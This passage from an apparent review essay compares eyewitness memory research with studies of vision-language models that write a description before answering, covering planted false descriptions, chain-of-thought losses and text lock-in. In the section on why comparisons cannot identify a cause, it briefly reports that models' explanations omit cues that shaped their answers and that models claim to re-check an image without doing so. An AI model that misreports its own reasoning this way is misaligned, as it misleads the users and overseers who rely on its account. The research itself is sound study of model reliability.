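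The form of the misinformation may also matter. *Protective Effects of Testing Across Misinformation Formats In the Household Scene Paradigm* (2020) contrasts many studies in which early testing made people more suggestible to misinformation in a narrative with newer studies in which it protected them against misleading questions. Form alone can't explain the difference, since Gabbert and colleagues found that early testing protected people against misinformation in a news report. What people see first may also matter, because earlier experiments with photographs of household scenes consistently found that testing protected people.

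Another possibility is that early recall helps when it lets people notice a conflict. Someone who has just written "syringe" is more likely to object to "chloroform rag". *Two sides of testing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the explanations for protection, along with the idea that recall strengthens the original memory. Its explanations for harm include the extra attention that tested details attract. A single early account could both protect and harm memory, which would explain why small changes in procedure reverse the result.

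The harm may also be less common than the early experiments suggest. *Retrieval-Enhanced Suggestibility* (Butler, 2020) notes that many attempts to find it produced mixed or null results. The fifty-year meta-analysis found that, on average, testing people after the event did not significantly change the misinformation effect. Testing may have protected witnesses in some experiments and harmed them in others, but the average gives little support to a general rule that witnesses who commit themselves early become hard to mislead. There is better evidence that they remember more of what they saw.

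### Line-ups after a detailed interview

The cognitive interview encourages the sort of detailed description that might cause verbal overshadowing and so impair a later identification. Finger and Pezdek (1999) found that people identified a face less accurately right after a cognitive interview than after a standard one, but that a delay before the test removed the harm. Bird and colleagues, however, cite an experiment by Pfeil (2016) in which people who had completed the Self-Administered Interview did better at a later line-up than people who had written a free account or recalled nothing.

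The booklet's instruction not to guess may contribute to that difference, because pressure to guess made overshadowing worse in earlier experiments. Two experiments with different interviews can't settle the matter, but they give no reason to avoid detailed interviews altogether. They suggest leaving some time between the interview and the line-up.

### How far the findings carry over to models

The largest difference between a witness and a vision-language model is that the witness can no longer see the scene. Over a week, the memory of an empty country road fades, and the witness may come to remember a barn that wasn't there. A model's visual tokens do not fade while it writes a reply, so explanations that depend on forgetting, such as the vaguer words people use after a delay, don't apply to a model that still has the image. The idea that recall makes a memory easier to disrupt doesn't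 apply either, because describing an image does not make it open to change.

If a model answers as though an image contains a barn when it plainly doesn't, the cause must be something other than forgetting. The model may have given the image too little weight or deferred to the user. Zhang's comparison of text lock-in with verbal overshadowing therefore describes a similar outcome but doesn't establish a shared cause. We also can't predict the size of the effects in models from their size in people.

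The comparison between models and witnesses is closer when looking at the image again wouldn't help. Dodd was concerned with listeners who can't independently check what they hear. A model can check whether there is a can of drain cleaner on the bench, but not whether the clear liquid is harmless. When judging the liquid, it is in much the same position as Loftus's students. It can only weigh the claim against indirect evidence, such as the wet funnel and the missing label.

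A model that answers from its caption alone is in a worse position than a witness, who still has some visual memory of the robber after describing him. But the caption stays exactly as written, unlike a witness's memory of what they told the police, which helps if the caption is right but also preserves any mistakes.

Verbal overshadowing also suggests that a description might do the most harm when something is hard to put into words, like a face or a wine, rather than easy, like an open can of drain cleaner. If the same is true of models, describing an image first should hurt more on tasks that depend on exact positions or subtle likeness than on tasks that depend on naming an obvious hazard. If the harm comes from shifting attention to separate features, describing an irrelevant part of the picture should also hurt. Researchers could test both predictions without assuming that a model processes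 faces as a person does.

Interview research suggests a risk in prompts that ask for everything visible, because such instructions lead people to report more true details and more false ones. The prompts also affect which details people report. In the first experiment by Bird and colleagues, the booklet, which has a section on offenders' appearance, produced an average of 18.5 correct details about people, compared with 7.8 in a free account. It made no significant difference to details about actions, objects or the setting. A prompt that asks about containers and labels might likewise lead the model to mention the drain cleaner, or to report a label that isn't there. An overall accuracy score would not separate these effects, so a safety test should count missed hazards and invented hazards separately.

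The order of observation and suggestion is the easiest feature of the human experiments to reproduce with a model. A developer can have the model describe the photo before it receives the user's message, then supply the claim and ask for a decision. Chan and colleagues used this order. The human results don't justify assuming that describing the photo first will protect the model. If it does, the most plausible reason is that the words "unlabelled bottle beside an open can of drain cleaner" make the conflict with the user's claim of "harmless" easier to notice.

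A question can raise a claim as a possibility ("Is this liquid harmless?") or presuppose it ("What can I mix with this harmless liquid?"). Loftus's students gave more false reports after questions that presupposed a claim than after direct questions. A comparable test on models would include both wordings and a version that doesn't mention harmlessness. It would also need photos for which the claim is true, as Chan and colleagues mixed correct details with false ones.

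## Comparisons of prompts: answering directly and describing first

Models are easier to test than witnesses because a researcher can give a model the same image and question twice, once asking only for an answer and once asking it to write something first, without the first trial affecting the second. However, most of these comparisons ask for chain of thought, and a prompt such as "Let's think step by step" doesn't specify how much of the image to describe, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of describing first.

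### Early gains on science and maths questions

Much of the early work used ScienceQA, a set of about 21,000 multiple-choice science questions with written explanations. *Learn to Explain* (2022), which introduced ScienceQA, reported that explanations improved a model trained on the questions by about 4%, but that model wrote its explanation after its answer. *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that the model's accuracy fell dramatically when it reasoned first.

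They used small models to investigate the problem, starting with one that received only the text of each question. They then trained two models separately, one to write the reasoning and one to read it and answer the question.

| Procedure | Input besides the question's text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | None | 81.6% |
| Reasoning, then answer | None | 69.3% |
| Answer, then reasoning | None | 69.7% |
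| Reasoning and answer by two models | None | 78.6% |
| Reasoning and answer by two models | Caption | 79.4% |
| Reasoning and answer by two models | Image features | 85.3% |

Zhang and colleagues attributed the wrong answers to hallucinated reasoning. In one example, a picture showed one magnet's north pole facing another's south pole. A model without the picture wrote that two south poles faced each other and concluded that the magnets would repel. Of 50 wrong answers they checked, 56% involved a hallucination like this. Giving the model image features corrected about 61% of those mistakes, while giving it captions barely improved accuracy.

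The figures support keeping the image available, but they are weaker evidence for reasoning before answering. The model that scored 81.6% had no image, so the rise to 85.3% combines the effects of the image and the reasoning. The model that answered before reasoning also did just as badly as the one that reasoned first, and hallucinated reasoning can't explain this because the answer came before it. Training one small model to produce both the reasoning and the answer may have been enough to lower its accuracy.

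In *Visual Description Grounding Reduces Hallucinations and Boosts Reasoning in LVLMs*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing description itself. They had GPT-4 rewrite visual questions so that a model could answer them without the image. Models did better on the rewritten questions than on the originals, and could also describe images fairly well. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that models often recognise what is in an image and know the relevant facts, but fail to connect the two.

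Their method has the model write a detailed description, then puts the description in front of the user's question and keeps the image available. It also changes how the model chooses each token of its answer. The model shortlists the most probable tokens, then scores each one by how well it fits the prompt, which now includes the description. Their formula uses a measure of the difference between probability distributions, but it simplifies to:

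$$q(w) = \frac{\max_j p(w \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{w'} \max_j p(w' \mid x_{<j})}$$

Here q(w) is the new probability of the token w, j runs over positions in the prompt, and w′ runs over the shortlist. A token scores highly if the model assigned it a high next-token probability at some position in the prompt. If "corrosive" and "harmless" were the only candidates, and their highest probabilities anywhere in the prompt were 0.30 and 0.02, the model would choose "corrosive" about 94% of the time.

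This makes the answer depend on the description, which helps only if the description is right. Describing a bottle as "water" would make "water" more likely in the answer too. Since the formula covers the whole prompt, a false claim in the user's message could have the same effect.

Ghosh and colleagues tested eight models on eight benchmarks and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. The method beat ordinary decoding on all of them. These are the results on four benchmarks for an older and a newer model:

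| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista (maths with figures) | 1.65 → 2.19 (+33%) | 2.97 → 3.59 (+21%) |
| MMMU (expert-level questions) | 1.35 → 1.62 (+20%) | 2.39 → 2.91 (+22%) |
| MMBench (mixed visual skills) | 2.89 → 3.12 (+8%) | 3.93 → 4.31 (+10%) |
| MME (mixed visual skills) | 3.54 → 3.70 (+5%) | 3.86 → 4.34 (+12%) |

In percentage terms, the gains on maths and expert questions look more exceptional than they are, because scores on those benchmarks started lower. For example, Qwen2-VL gained 0.62 points (21%) on MathVista and 0.48 points (12%) on MME. LLaVA-1.5's 33% gain is only about half a point, and its answers were still poor.

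Performance dropped when Ghosh and colleagues removed the new scoring rule, so a developer who only adds "describe the image first" to a prompt should expect a smaller gain. Performance also dropped when they removed the image, which suggests that the models did not rely on the description alone. More advanced captioning models improved the results. The researchers also show two cases where a wrong description led to a hallucinated answer, and they list such errors as a limitation of the method.

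### Recognising faces

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks on which chain of thought makes models worse, starting from tasks on which thinking in words makes people worse. One of these was the line-up that followed the robbery video. Their version has 500 problems with 2,500 generated faces. In each problem, the model sees a face and has to find the same person among five other faces. All the faces in a problem have the same race, gender, age group, eye colour, and hair length, colour and type, so a description of these features cannot identify the right one.

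There was no delay, and every face stayed in the model's input. The two prompts differed only by the sentence "Let's think step by step". Guessing would score 20%.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% | −3.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0% | 54.6% | −11.4 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% | −12.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% | −14.4 |
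| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8% | 13.8% | −2.0 |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2% | 6.0% | −3.2 |

All six models did worse with chain of thought, though the 2-point drop was not statistically significant. The InternVL2 results show little about its effect, because those models couldn't do the task even without it. The weaker models often replied that all the pictures showed the same person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by only 3 points, but its error rate more than doubled, from 2.2% to 5.2%.

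The researchers suspected that chain of thought might just make a model mix up the pictures. They gave GPT-4o 100 simpler problems, each with only two pictures, and asked whether both showed the same person. Chain of thought still lowered its accuracy, from 72% to 62%.

These results look like verbal overshadowing, but another follow-up test fits that explanation poorly. If the harm comes from words failing to capture the differences between similar faces, it should shrink when the faces differ in hair, age and so on. Liu, Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 such problems, and its accuracy fell from 61% to 32%, more than twice the drop on the original problems. One test of one model doesn't rule out overshadowing, but it suggests that something besides a lack of suitable words was involved. In one failure shown in the paper, GPT-4o compared features that are easy to name, writing that two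 pictures showed the same ear shape and hairstyle, and then chose the wrong person.

Another test used an adapted version of a puzzle that people solve better by imagining a movement than by reasoning in words. The model sees two cups of different shapes and has to choose how much water to put in one so that both would start to spill at the same tilt. Chain of thought changed the accuracy of five models by −8 to +2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With 100 puzzles, the test could detect only large effects.

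Liu, Geng and colleagues chose tasks they expected to cause trouble, so we can't infer from their results how often chain of thought hurts in general.

### Judging depth and position

*Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) makes a much broader comparison, using 13 multiple-choice benchmarks about where things are. Some test position in a flat picture, such as whether one object is left of another, while others involve depth, movement or several views of a scene. The plain prompt told the model that it was a spatial-reasoning assistant, and the other prompt also told it to write out its thinking before answering.

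| Model | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.5% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.7% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.1% | 64.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.4% | 61.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 65.4% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5 | 69.7% | 69.0% |

The drop of about 3 points in the Qwen2.5-VL models was nearly the same for the smallest model and one 24 times its size. The GPT models' scores barely changed between prompts. Kancheti and colleagues noticed that the GPT models wrote much less (about 350 characters for GPT-5-mini, compared with about 3,600 for an open reasoning model). They suggest that this brevity helped the GPT models avoid hallucination. But the plain prompt didn't forbid reasoning, so a model that reasons in hidden text could do so under either prompt, which would also make the scores similar.

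Writing before answering may be less of a problem for newer models. Zhang found that it often hurt open models on spatial questions but did not hurt six frontier closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Kancheti and colleagues also replaced every image with a blank grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was then always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose this option 76% of the time with the plain prompt but only 43% with the chain-of-thought prompt. Some models trained to reason did far worse, including GThinker, which chose it less than 6% of the time. Another, ViGoRL, wrote that a cave entrance was at the bottom of the grey image and gave its coordinates.

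This is clear evidence that writing can lead a model to invent a scene instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The result for ViGoRL needs a caveat, because its usual prompt told it to pick the most relevant option when the answer was unclear. The test also doesn't prove Kancheti and colleagues' claim that invention caused the losses on real images. GThinker almost never recognised that the grey image held no answer, yet it scored 62.5% with real images, about the same as the model it was built from. A model that invents a scene when there is nothing to see may therefore still use a real image.

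### What an average can hide

The average over 13 benchmarks conceals gains and losses. The table gives the change in points with the chain-of-thought prompt on some of them.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | −2.6 | −7.6 | −3.6 |
| CV-Bench 3D | −7.7 | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| OmniSpatial | −4.8 | −4.8 | −0.7 |
| RealWorldQA | −6.0 | +2.8 | −3.0 |
| SAT-Real | −3.9 | +3.7 | +4.3 |
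| SpatialBench | −1.1 | +5.0 | +0.7 |
| 3DSRBench | +1.7 | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| Average of all 13 | −3.0 | −0.6 | +0.5 |

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model trained to reason, seems almost unaffected by chain of thought on average, but it lost nearly 8 points on one benchmark and gained 5 on another. All three models improved slightly on 3DSRBench, which tests position and orientation in three dimensions, so chain of thought doesn't hurt every kind of spatial question. The gains on SAT-Real and SpatialBench are less certain, because these benchmarks have only 150 and 174 questions. Each counts as much in the average as 3DSRBench, which has 5,200 questions.

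A few extreme results can also account for much of an average change. InternVL3.5-38B lost 4.5 points on average, but more than half of that loss came from two benchmarks that require comparing several images. On one of them, its score fell from 30.6% to 12.7%, which is so low for a multiple-choice test that the model may often have failed to give a usable answer.

Of the eight reasoning models that other groups had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, six did better with the plain prompt, by up to 1.8 points. The average over all eight still favours chain of thought by about 2 points because of GThinker, whose score dropped by 23 points without its usual instructions. It often produced nothing but blank lines, so the drop reflects a formatting failure and isn't evidence that reasoning helped it see.

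Even the score on a single benchmark hides which answers changed:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{\text{answers corrected} - \text{answers spoiled}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Suppose a test has 100 photos of workbenches, half of them dangerous. Describing each photo first stops the model from refusing to help with 10 photos of harmless bottles, but makes it overlook the drain cleaner in 10 dangerous photos. Its accuracy stays the same, but its answers are more likely to get someone hurt.

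### What a description can leave out

If a model recognises the can of drain cleaner but doesn't connect it with the bottle, writing "an open can of drain cleaner" could help. Ghosh and colleagues had this type of failure in mind. But a description can't supply anything the model is unable to put into words.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) investigated this second type of failure in *Hidden in plain sight*. They used six tasks that depend heavily on vision, such as finding the point in one picture that corresponds to a marked point in another. Vision-language models often did no better than chance, although their visual encoders held the information needed to answer correctly. The models' choices also resembled answers given without the image.

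The researchers could recover the information about as accurately from every layer, so the model had not lost it along the way. Adjusting the prompt helped only somewhat. Fu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was probably the language model's ability to interpret the encoder's output. *Seeing but Not Believing* describes a similar gap in models that attend to the right part of an image but give the wrong answer.

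Neither study compared describing first with direct answering. But the same language model writes both the description and the answer, so a detail it can't interpret will probably be missing from both. Asking for more detail might then produce a longer description that still lacks the detail that matters. In the workbench photo, the model could probably name the open can easily, but it might have trouble working out whether the funnel had been in this bottle or the one behind it.

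### The pattern by type of task

These comparisons suggest that the effect of describing an image first depends on whether words can express the information needed to answer the question, and whether the model can describe that information correctly.

| Task | Effect of writing first | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step science and maths | Often helpful when the image stays available | Zhang and colleagues; Ghosh and colleagues |
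| Text and charts | Unclear | No separate comparison in these studies |
| Faces | Harmful in the older models tested | Liu, Geng and colleagues |
| Depth and position | Small average losses in many open models, little change in GPT models | Kancheti and colleagues |

Writing suits multi-step problems because the model can record an intermediate result and use it in the next step. To decide whether magnets attract, for example, it has to identify the facing poles and then apply a rule. Writing "north faces south" separates these steps and keeps all the information the rule needs. But if the model misreads one pole, it will get the wrong answer even if it applies the rule correctly.

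Printed text should be the easiest thing to describe, since the model can copy a label exactly if it can read it. Charts are harder because a description may omit the value the question asks about. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, models hallucinated more when describing images such as charts and mathematical figures than when describing everyday scenes. They also note that some earlier methods that had models list objects and their relations worked well on real-world scenes but often struggled with charts. Their own method improved the overall score on a mixed benchmark in which 218 of the 1,500 questions were about charts, but that doesn't establish an effect on charts specifically.

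A loss on faces is unsurprising because faces are hard to describe precisely. A loss on depth and position is less obvious, because a sentence like "the can is in front of the bottle" describes the arrangement adequately. But a model can write that sentence just as easily when it's false. A safety decision can involve several of these tasks, such as reading a label, locating a container and combining both with knowledge about chemicals. An average for one type of task can't predict the outcome of the whole decision.

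### Why these comparisons cannot identify the cause

When a model does worse after writing before it answers, it may have relied on a false sentence in its own text, failed to use a true one or looked at the wrong part of the image. The prompt may also have changed something unrelated to what the model wrote. In the face experiment, Liu, Geng and colleagues allowed 10 tokens for a direct answer and 1,000 for chain of thought, so with chain of thought the model had to give its choice in a different format and much later.

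The wording of the instruction also matters. GThinker averaged 62.5% with the chain-of-thought prompt used in its training and 59.6% with a simpler one. That difference is about as large as the usual loss from chain of thought in the Qwen2.5-VL models, so a comparison of only two prompts can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the prompt's wording.

Reading what the model wrote doesn't settle the matter either, as the warning from *VRIQ* implies. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites research in which models' explanations often left out cues that had influenced their answers, especially cues from images. It also cites a study in which models claimed to re-examine an image without doing so. So if a model writes "checking the photo again, the bottle has no label", that isn't evidence that it checked.

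An improvement is just as ambiguous, because the request to describe may have made the model use the image more carefully, regardless of what it wrote. To find out whether the description mattered, researchers have to change either the description or the image while keeping the other the same.

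## Intervention experiments: changing the description or the image

### Planting a false description

Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a test called MMHalSnowball, which keeps the image and replaces the description with a false one. In a preliminary trial, they had three models, including GPT-4V, describe pictures in detail. When a description contained a hallucination, they asked the model a question about it, both in the same conversation and in a fresh one. Among questions that a model answered correctly in the fresh conversation, more than 59% of the answers given after the description repeated the hallucination.

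The main experiment used 4,973 questions about photographs. For each question, ChatGPT replaced the correct answer with a false one and wrote a detailed description of the picture that matched the false answer. The tested model then received a conversation in which it appeared to have already given this description, followed by the question. As a control, it received only the photo and the question.

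| Model | Correct, question alone | Correct, after the false description | Correct answers that changed to the planted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 75% | 3% | 93% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 71% | 15% | 78% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 78% | 20% | 72% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 62% | 21% | 66% |
| GPT-4V | 60% | 52% | 23% |

The open models lost between 31 and 73 points, even though the photo was available throughout. GPT-4V lost only 8, and some of its replies corrected the false description. False relations between objects misled the models least often. Invented objects misled them almost every time, which is worrying for cases like the imaginary skull-and-crossbones sticker.

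These models are old, and the test shows a worst case because each planted mistake concerned the detail the question asked about. It measures how much damage a wrong description can do, but not how often models write one. A model may also have repeated the mistake to stay consistent with what appeared to be its own earlier reply. Zhong and colleagues reduced the effect by more than 24% without any training, by shifting the model's token probabilities towards those it produces when the image and the current question get more emphasis. So some of the visual information needed for a better answer was still available to the model.

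Zhang mentions a related experiment in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave misleading captions, or the start of a wrong line of reasoning, to models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. This extends the planted-error approach to models trained to reason, but the researchers again supplied the error.

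### How much weight the text should get

A model that gives some weight to text isn't necessarily making a mistake. If a photo is blurred and the accompanying text is usually right, relying on the text is sensible. Psychologists study this trade-off with cue-conflict experiments, in which two sources of information disagree and the answer shows how much each one counted. The standard of comparison is an ideal observer, which gives each source a weight in proportion to its reliability:

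$$w_{\text{image}} = \frac{r_{\text{image}}}{r_{\text{image}} + r_{\text{text}}}$$

Reliability, r, is usually the inverse of the variance of the errors. If the image is four times as reliable as the text, it should get 80% of the weight.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, ran such experiments on six vision-language models. As reliability changed, the models shifted weight between image and text in the right direction, but only 11–82% as much as an ideal observer would. Many answers copied the text. Such a model may give a clear photo of a can of drain cleaner more weight than a blurred one, but still too little.

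Xie and Alanwar's robot tests suggest how a model could come to ignore a source altogether. A robot policy, which is a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, carried out the instructed task in 97% of trials when only the instruction identified the task. When the layout of the scene also identified it, the policy didn't need the instruction in training, and it followed a conflicting instruction in 0% of trials. A policy from another family followed the conflicting instruction in 28% of trials, so the outcome depends on how developers train the model. Xie and Alanwar also added a visual tag that identified the task to every training image, but the policy never learned to use it because the language input was already enough. By analogy, a vision-language model whose training texts nearly always match their images might never learn to check one against the other, although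 the robot tests don't establish this.

### Ruling out length, format and a forgotten image

Zhang studied false sentences that models wrote themselves. Zhang tested 15 open models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, and six closed ones. Every question was about a spatial relation, such as whether one shape was in front of another, and had two possible answers.

For the open models, Zhang appended "Answer: (" and took the option letter to which the model assigned the higher probability. In direct answering, Zhang added this text straight after the question. In the other condition, the model first wrote up to 512 tokens after "Let's think step by step." The answer had the same form in both conditions, which avoids a problem in the face experiment by Liu, Geng and colleagues.

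Writing could still lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to what the model writes. The extra tokens might disturb the answer, or the image might lose influence as the text gets longer. Zhang tested the first possibility by replacing the model's reasoning with an equally long passage about the history of papermaking, and the second by showing the image again after the reasoning. The table gives accuracy on 2,850 questions.

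| Model | Direct | After irrelevant text | After own reasoning | After own reasoning, image shown again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.9% | 86.6% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89.6% | 88.7% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.4% | 74.1% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 74.5% | 74.4% | 72.8% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 91.6% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
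| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 92.8% | 92.8% | 91.4% | Not tested |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.3% | 84.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% |

Irrelevant text made little difference when it was in a separate turn. In the same turn as the answer, it lowered one model's score by 9.3 points because the model chose one option letter too often, so uncontrolled differences in format can have a large effect. Showing the image again recovered less than a point. The content of the reasoning must therefore explain most of the change.

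The overall loss depends heavily on 500 drawings in which the front shape was always larger. Without them, the average loss across the eight models shrinks from 3.9 to 2.1 points, and only three models do significantly worse after reasoning, while one does significantly better.

Writing before answering can help a model that relies on a misleading visual cue. Many of these models treat whatever is lower in the picture as closer. Zhang's cue-factorial set contains 1,600 questions in which neither vertical position nor size predicts which of two shapes is in front, so a model has to use how they overlap. When answering directly, four of the seven main models still chose the lower shape at least 85% of the time. Writing first weakened this bias in all 13 open models tested on the set. This made most of the models that depended on position more accurate, but some that already used the overlap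 became less accurate.

These gains and losses largely cancelled out on 767 other questions about natural images. The change in accuracy after reasoning ranged from −3.1 to +1.3 points across the seven main models, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

### The sentence at which the answer turns

To find where the reasoning went wrong, Zhang checked which answer the model favoured after each sentence. The analysis covered questions that a model answered correctly when asked directly but got wrong after reasoning. The probability of the correct answer stayed high for a while, then fell below 0.5 at one sentence, which Zhang calls the commit sentence, and never recovered. Two or three sentences before that point, it had averaged 0.73.

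The drop at the commit sentence is true by definition, so the sentence's content is of more interest. The commit sentence stated a spatial relation in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model, which was 10–32 percentage points more often than sentences at similar positions. In the drawings where the front shape was larger, the statement contradicted the image in 88% of the commit sentences that could be checked, compared with 9% of similar sentences from reasoning that led to a correct answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra made these judgments, and Zhang agreed with them on 23 of 24 sentences in a small check.

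A false sentence doesn't always change the model's answer. In 58% of 120 failures by Qwen3-VL-8B, the model had already written a false relation before the commit sentence. These earlier mistakes changed the probability of the correct answer by less than half a percentage point on average, but the commit sentence lowered it by 91 points. The earlier sentences mostly described the overlap, while the commit sentence usually stated which shape was in front or behind. This suggests that a mistake does the most harm when the model states it as a claim that settles the question. Wording alone can't explain the difference, though, because some early sentences stated the wrong depth order outright without changing which answer the model favoured.

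Zhang then sorted 3,014 failures on the drawn scenes by the last relation the model had written before its conclusion. The relation was false in 57% of the failures and true in 24%. The remaining 20% contained no explicit relation (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding).

When models had written a true relation, they mostly failed on questions that reversed it. For example, a model that had written that F is in front of K might have to infer that K is behind F. Models answered 29.5% of these reversed questions wrong, compared with 2.4% of questions that repeated the relation. Molmo-7B-D did especially badly on reversed questions. After Zhang inserted a true sentence saying that F was in front, Molmo-7B-D correctly answered 99% of matching questions but only 17% of questions asking whether K was behind F.

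Some of the correct visual information survived inside the models while they wrote false sentences. Zhang trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three models at the word that stated the relation, and it recovered the true depth order with 88–93% accuracy. When a grey image replaced the drawing, accuracy was still 69–78%, because the preceding text contained clues. The difference between these figures is therefore a better measure of what came from the image than the 88–93% alone. Pushing the internal activity towards the true relation produced no net gain in accuracy, so finding the information doesn't prove that the model could have used it. Fu and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model encodes and what it answers.

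### Swapping the image while the text stays the same

Text lock-in is a problem in which the image no longer affects a model's answer once the text exists. It differs from ordinary consistency between a model's answer and its own reasoning, which is usually good. Zhang tested for lock-in by keeping the text fixed and changing the image.

One version used 151 photographs and questions about left and right. Mirroring a photo reverses the correct answer but leaves the scene looking natural. The model wrote its reasoning about the original photo, and Zhang removed the concluding sentence that stated the answer. The model then answered from this text twice, once with the original photo and once with the mirrored one. The image effect is:

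$$E = 100 \times \left[\,P(a \mid \text{original image}) - P(a \mid \text{swapped image})\,\right]$$

Here, *a* is the correct answer for the original image. A model that always follows the image scores 100, and one that ignores it scores 0.

| Model | Image effect, direct answering | Image effect, own text held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 48.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.5 | 0.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 82.8 | 3.3 |
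| Phi-3.5-Vision | 55.6 | 1.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 55.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.1 | 1.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 81.5 | 10.6 |
| Mean | 69.6 | 3.4 |

125 of the texts were already false for the original photo. In those cases the model had the right photo and a wrong sentence about it, as it would in ordinary use, and it never gave the correct answer. These cases matter because there are two fair objections to the image-swap results: nobody swaps the image in ordinary use, and a model might reasonably trust what it has just written.

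The result also holds for other images. Zhang pasted pairs of objects cut from photographs onto natural backgrounds, then swapped which object was on top. The mean image effect fell from 20.5 points with direct answering to 3.0 with the text held fixed. The effect was small even with direct answering because the task was hard for the models, whose average accuracy was 64%.

Removing only the final answer might leave other sentences that give it away, such as "so the circle must be on top". Zhang therefore repeated the test on drawn scenes with stricter rules for removing conclusions. The image effect rose by more than a few points in only two of eight models. The largest rise was in Qwen3-VL-32B, from 0.1 to 24.2, which is still far below its 92.8 for direct answering. The looser rule had exaggerated lock-in for this model, making it look nearly total.

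Lock-in can also build up over several sentences. In texts by Qwen3-VL-8B that led to correct answers, the image effect fell from 47 points to 27 after the first true relation, and to 8 two sentences later. A one-sentence description may therefore leave more room for correction than a long paragraph, although Zhang didn't test this directly.

Zhang also blocked the model's access to parts of its input. Cutting all the text off from the image changed 27–54% of direct answers, but only 2–9% of answers that followed the model's own reasoning. Blocking access to the last written relation changed 10–24% of the answers that followed reasoning, so those answers depended more on that one sentence than on the whole image.

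### Correcting the first claim

If false sentences cause wrong answers, replacing them with true ones should help. Zhang took the first sentence in each text that stated which shape was in front and replaced it with the true relation. The model then continued from there and answered. In a control condition, Zhang replaced the same sentence with a neutral one about looking carefully at the shapes.

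| Model | Direct | Own reasoning | Neutral sentence | True first claim | True first claim minus direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 69.4% | 54.4% | 57.9% | 85.3% | +15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0% | 67.1% | 65.7% | 95.2% | +27.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77.6% | 67.0% | 65.0% | 97.0% | +19.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65.1% | 58.7% | 58.2% | 100.0% | +34.9 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 91.2% | 76.1% | 74.9% | 79.0% | −12.3 |
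| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.1% | 68.5% | 70.4% | 98.4% | +14.3 |

Five of the six models scored 14–35 points higher when their description began with a true claim than when they answered directly. Deleting the first claim didn't help, because the models then made new mistakes at a similar rate. Correcting it but leaving the rest of the description unchanged didn't help much either, so the first claim affects the answer mainly by influencing what the model writes next.

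Molmo-7B-D is an exception because even a correct description can fail if the model can't use its wording. In a related test on its failures, three true sentences with "in front of" led to 40–60% accuracy, while one with "behind" led to 89%.

Inserting a true claim gives the best evidence that accurate text can improve a visual judgment. It isn't a usable method, since the person who inserts the claim must already know the answer. False claims also have a strong effect. In Qwen3-VL-32B, which scored 96% when answering directly, a true first claim raised accuracy to 99% and a false one lowered it to 18%.

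### When writing helps and when it hurts

These results lead to a formula for the change in accuracy. Let D be the accuracy of direct answering and W the share of written relations that are true. Let a_T be the rate at which answers follow a true relation, and a_F the rate at which they follow a false one.

With only two possible answers, a model that writes first can be right in two ways. It can write a true relation and follow it, which happens in a share W × a_T of cases. Or it can write a false relation and go against it, which happens in a share (1 − W) × (1 − a_F). Its accuracy, C, is the sum:

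$$C = a_T W + (1 - a_F)(1 - W)$$

Subtracting D, and writing a_T W as W − (1 − a_T)W, gives:

$$C - D = (W - D) + (1 - a_F)(1 - W) - (1 - a_T)W$$

The term W − D compares what the model writes with what it would have answered directly. The middle term counts false relations that did no harm, and the last term counts true relations that the model failed to use.

For Molmo-7B-D on the cue-factorial set, W is 93.0%, D is 88.1%, a_T is 79% and a_F is 71%:

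| Term | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| W − D | 93.0 − 88.1 | +4.9 |
| (1 − a_F)(1 − W) | 0.29 × 7.0 | +2.0 |
| −(1 − a_T)W | −0.21 × 93.0 | −19.5 |
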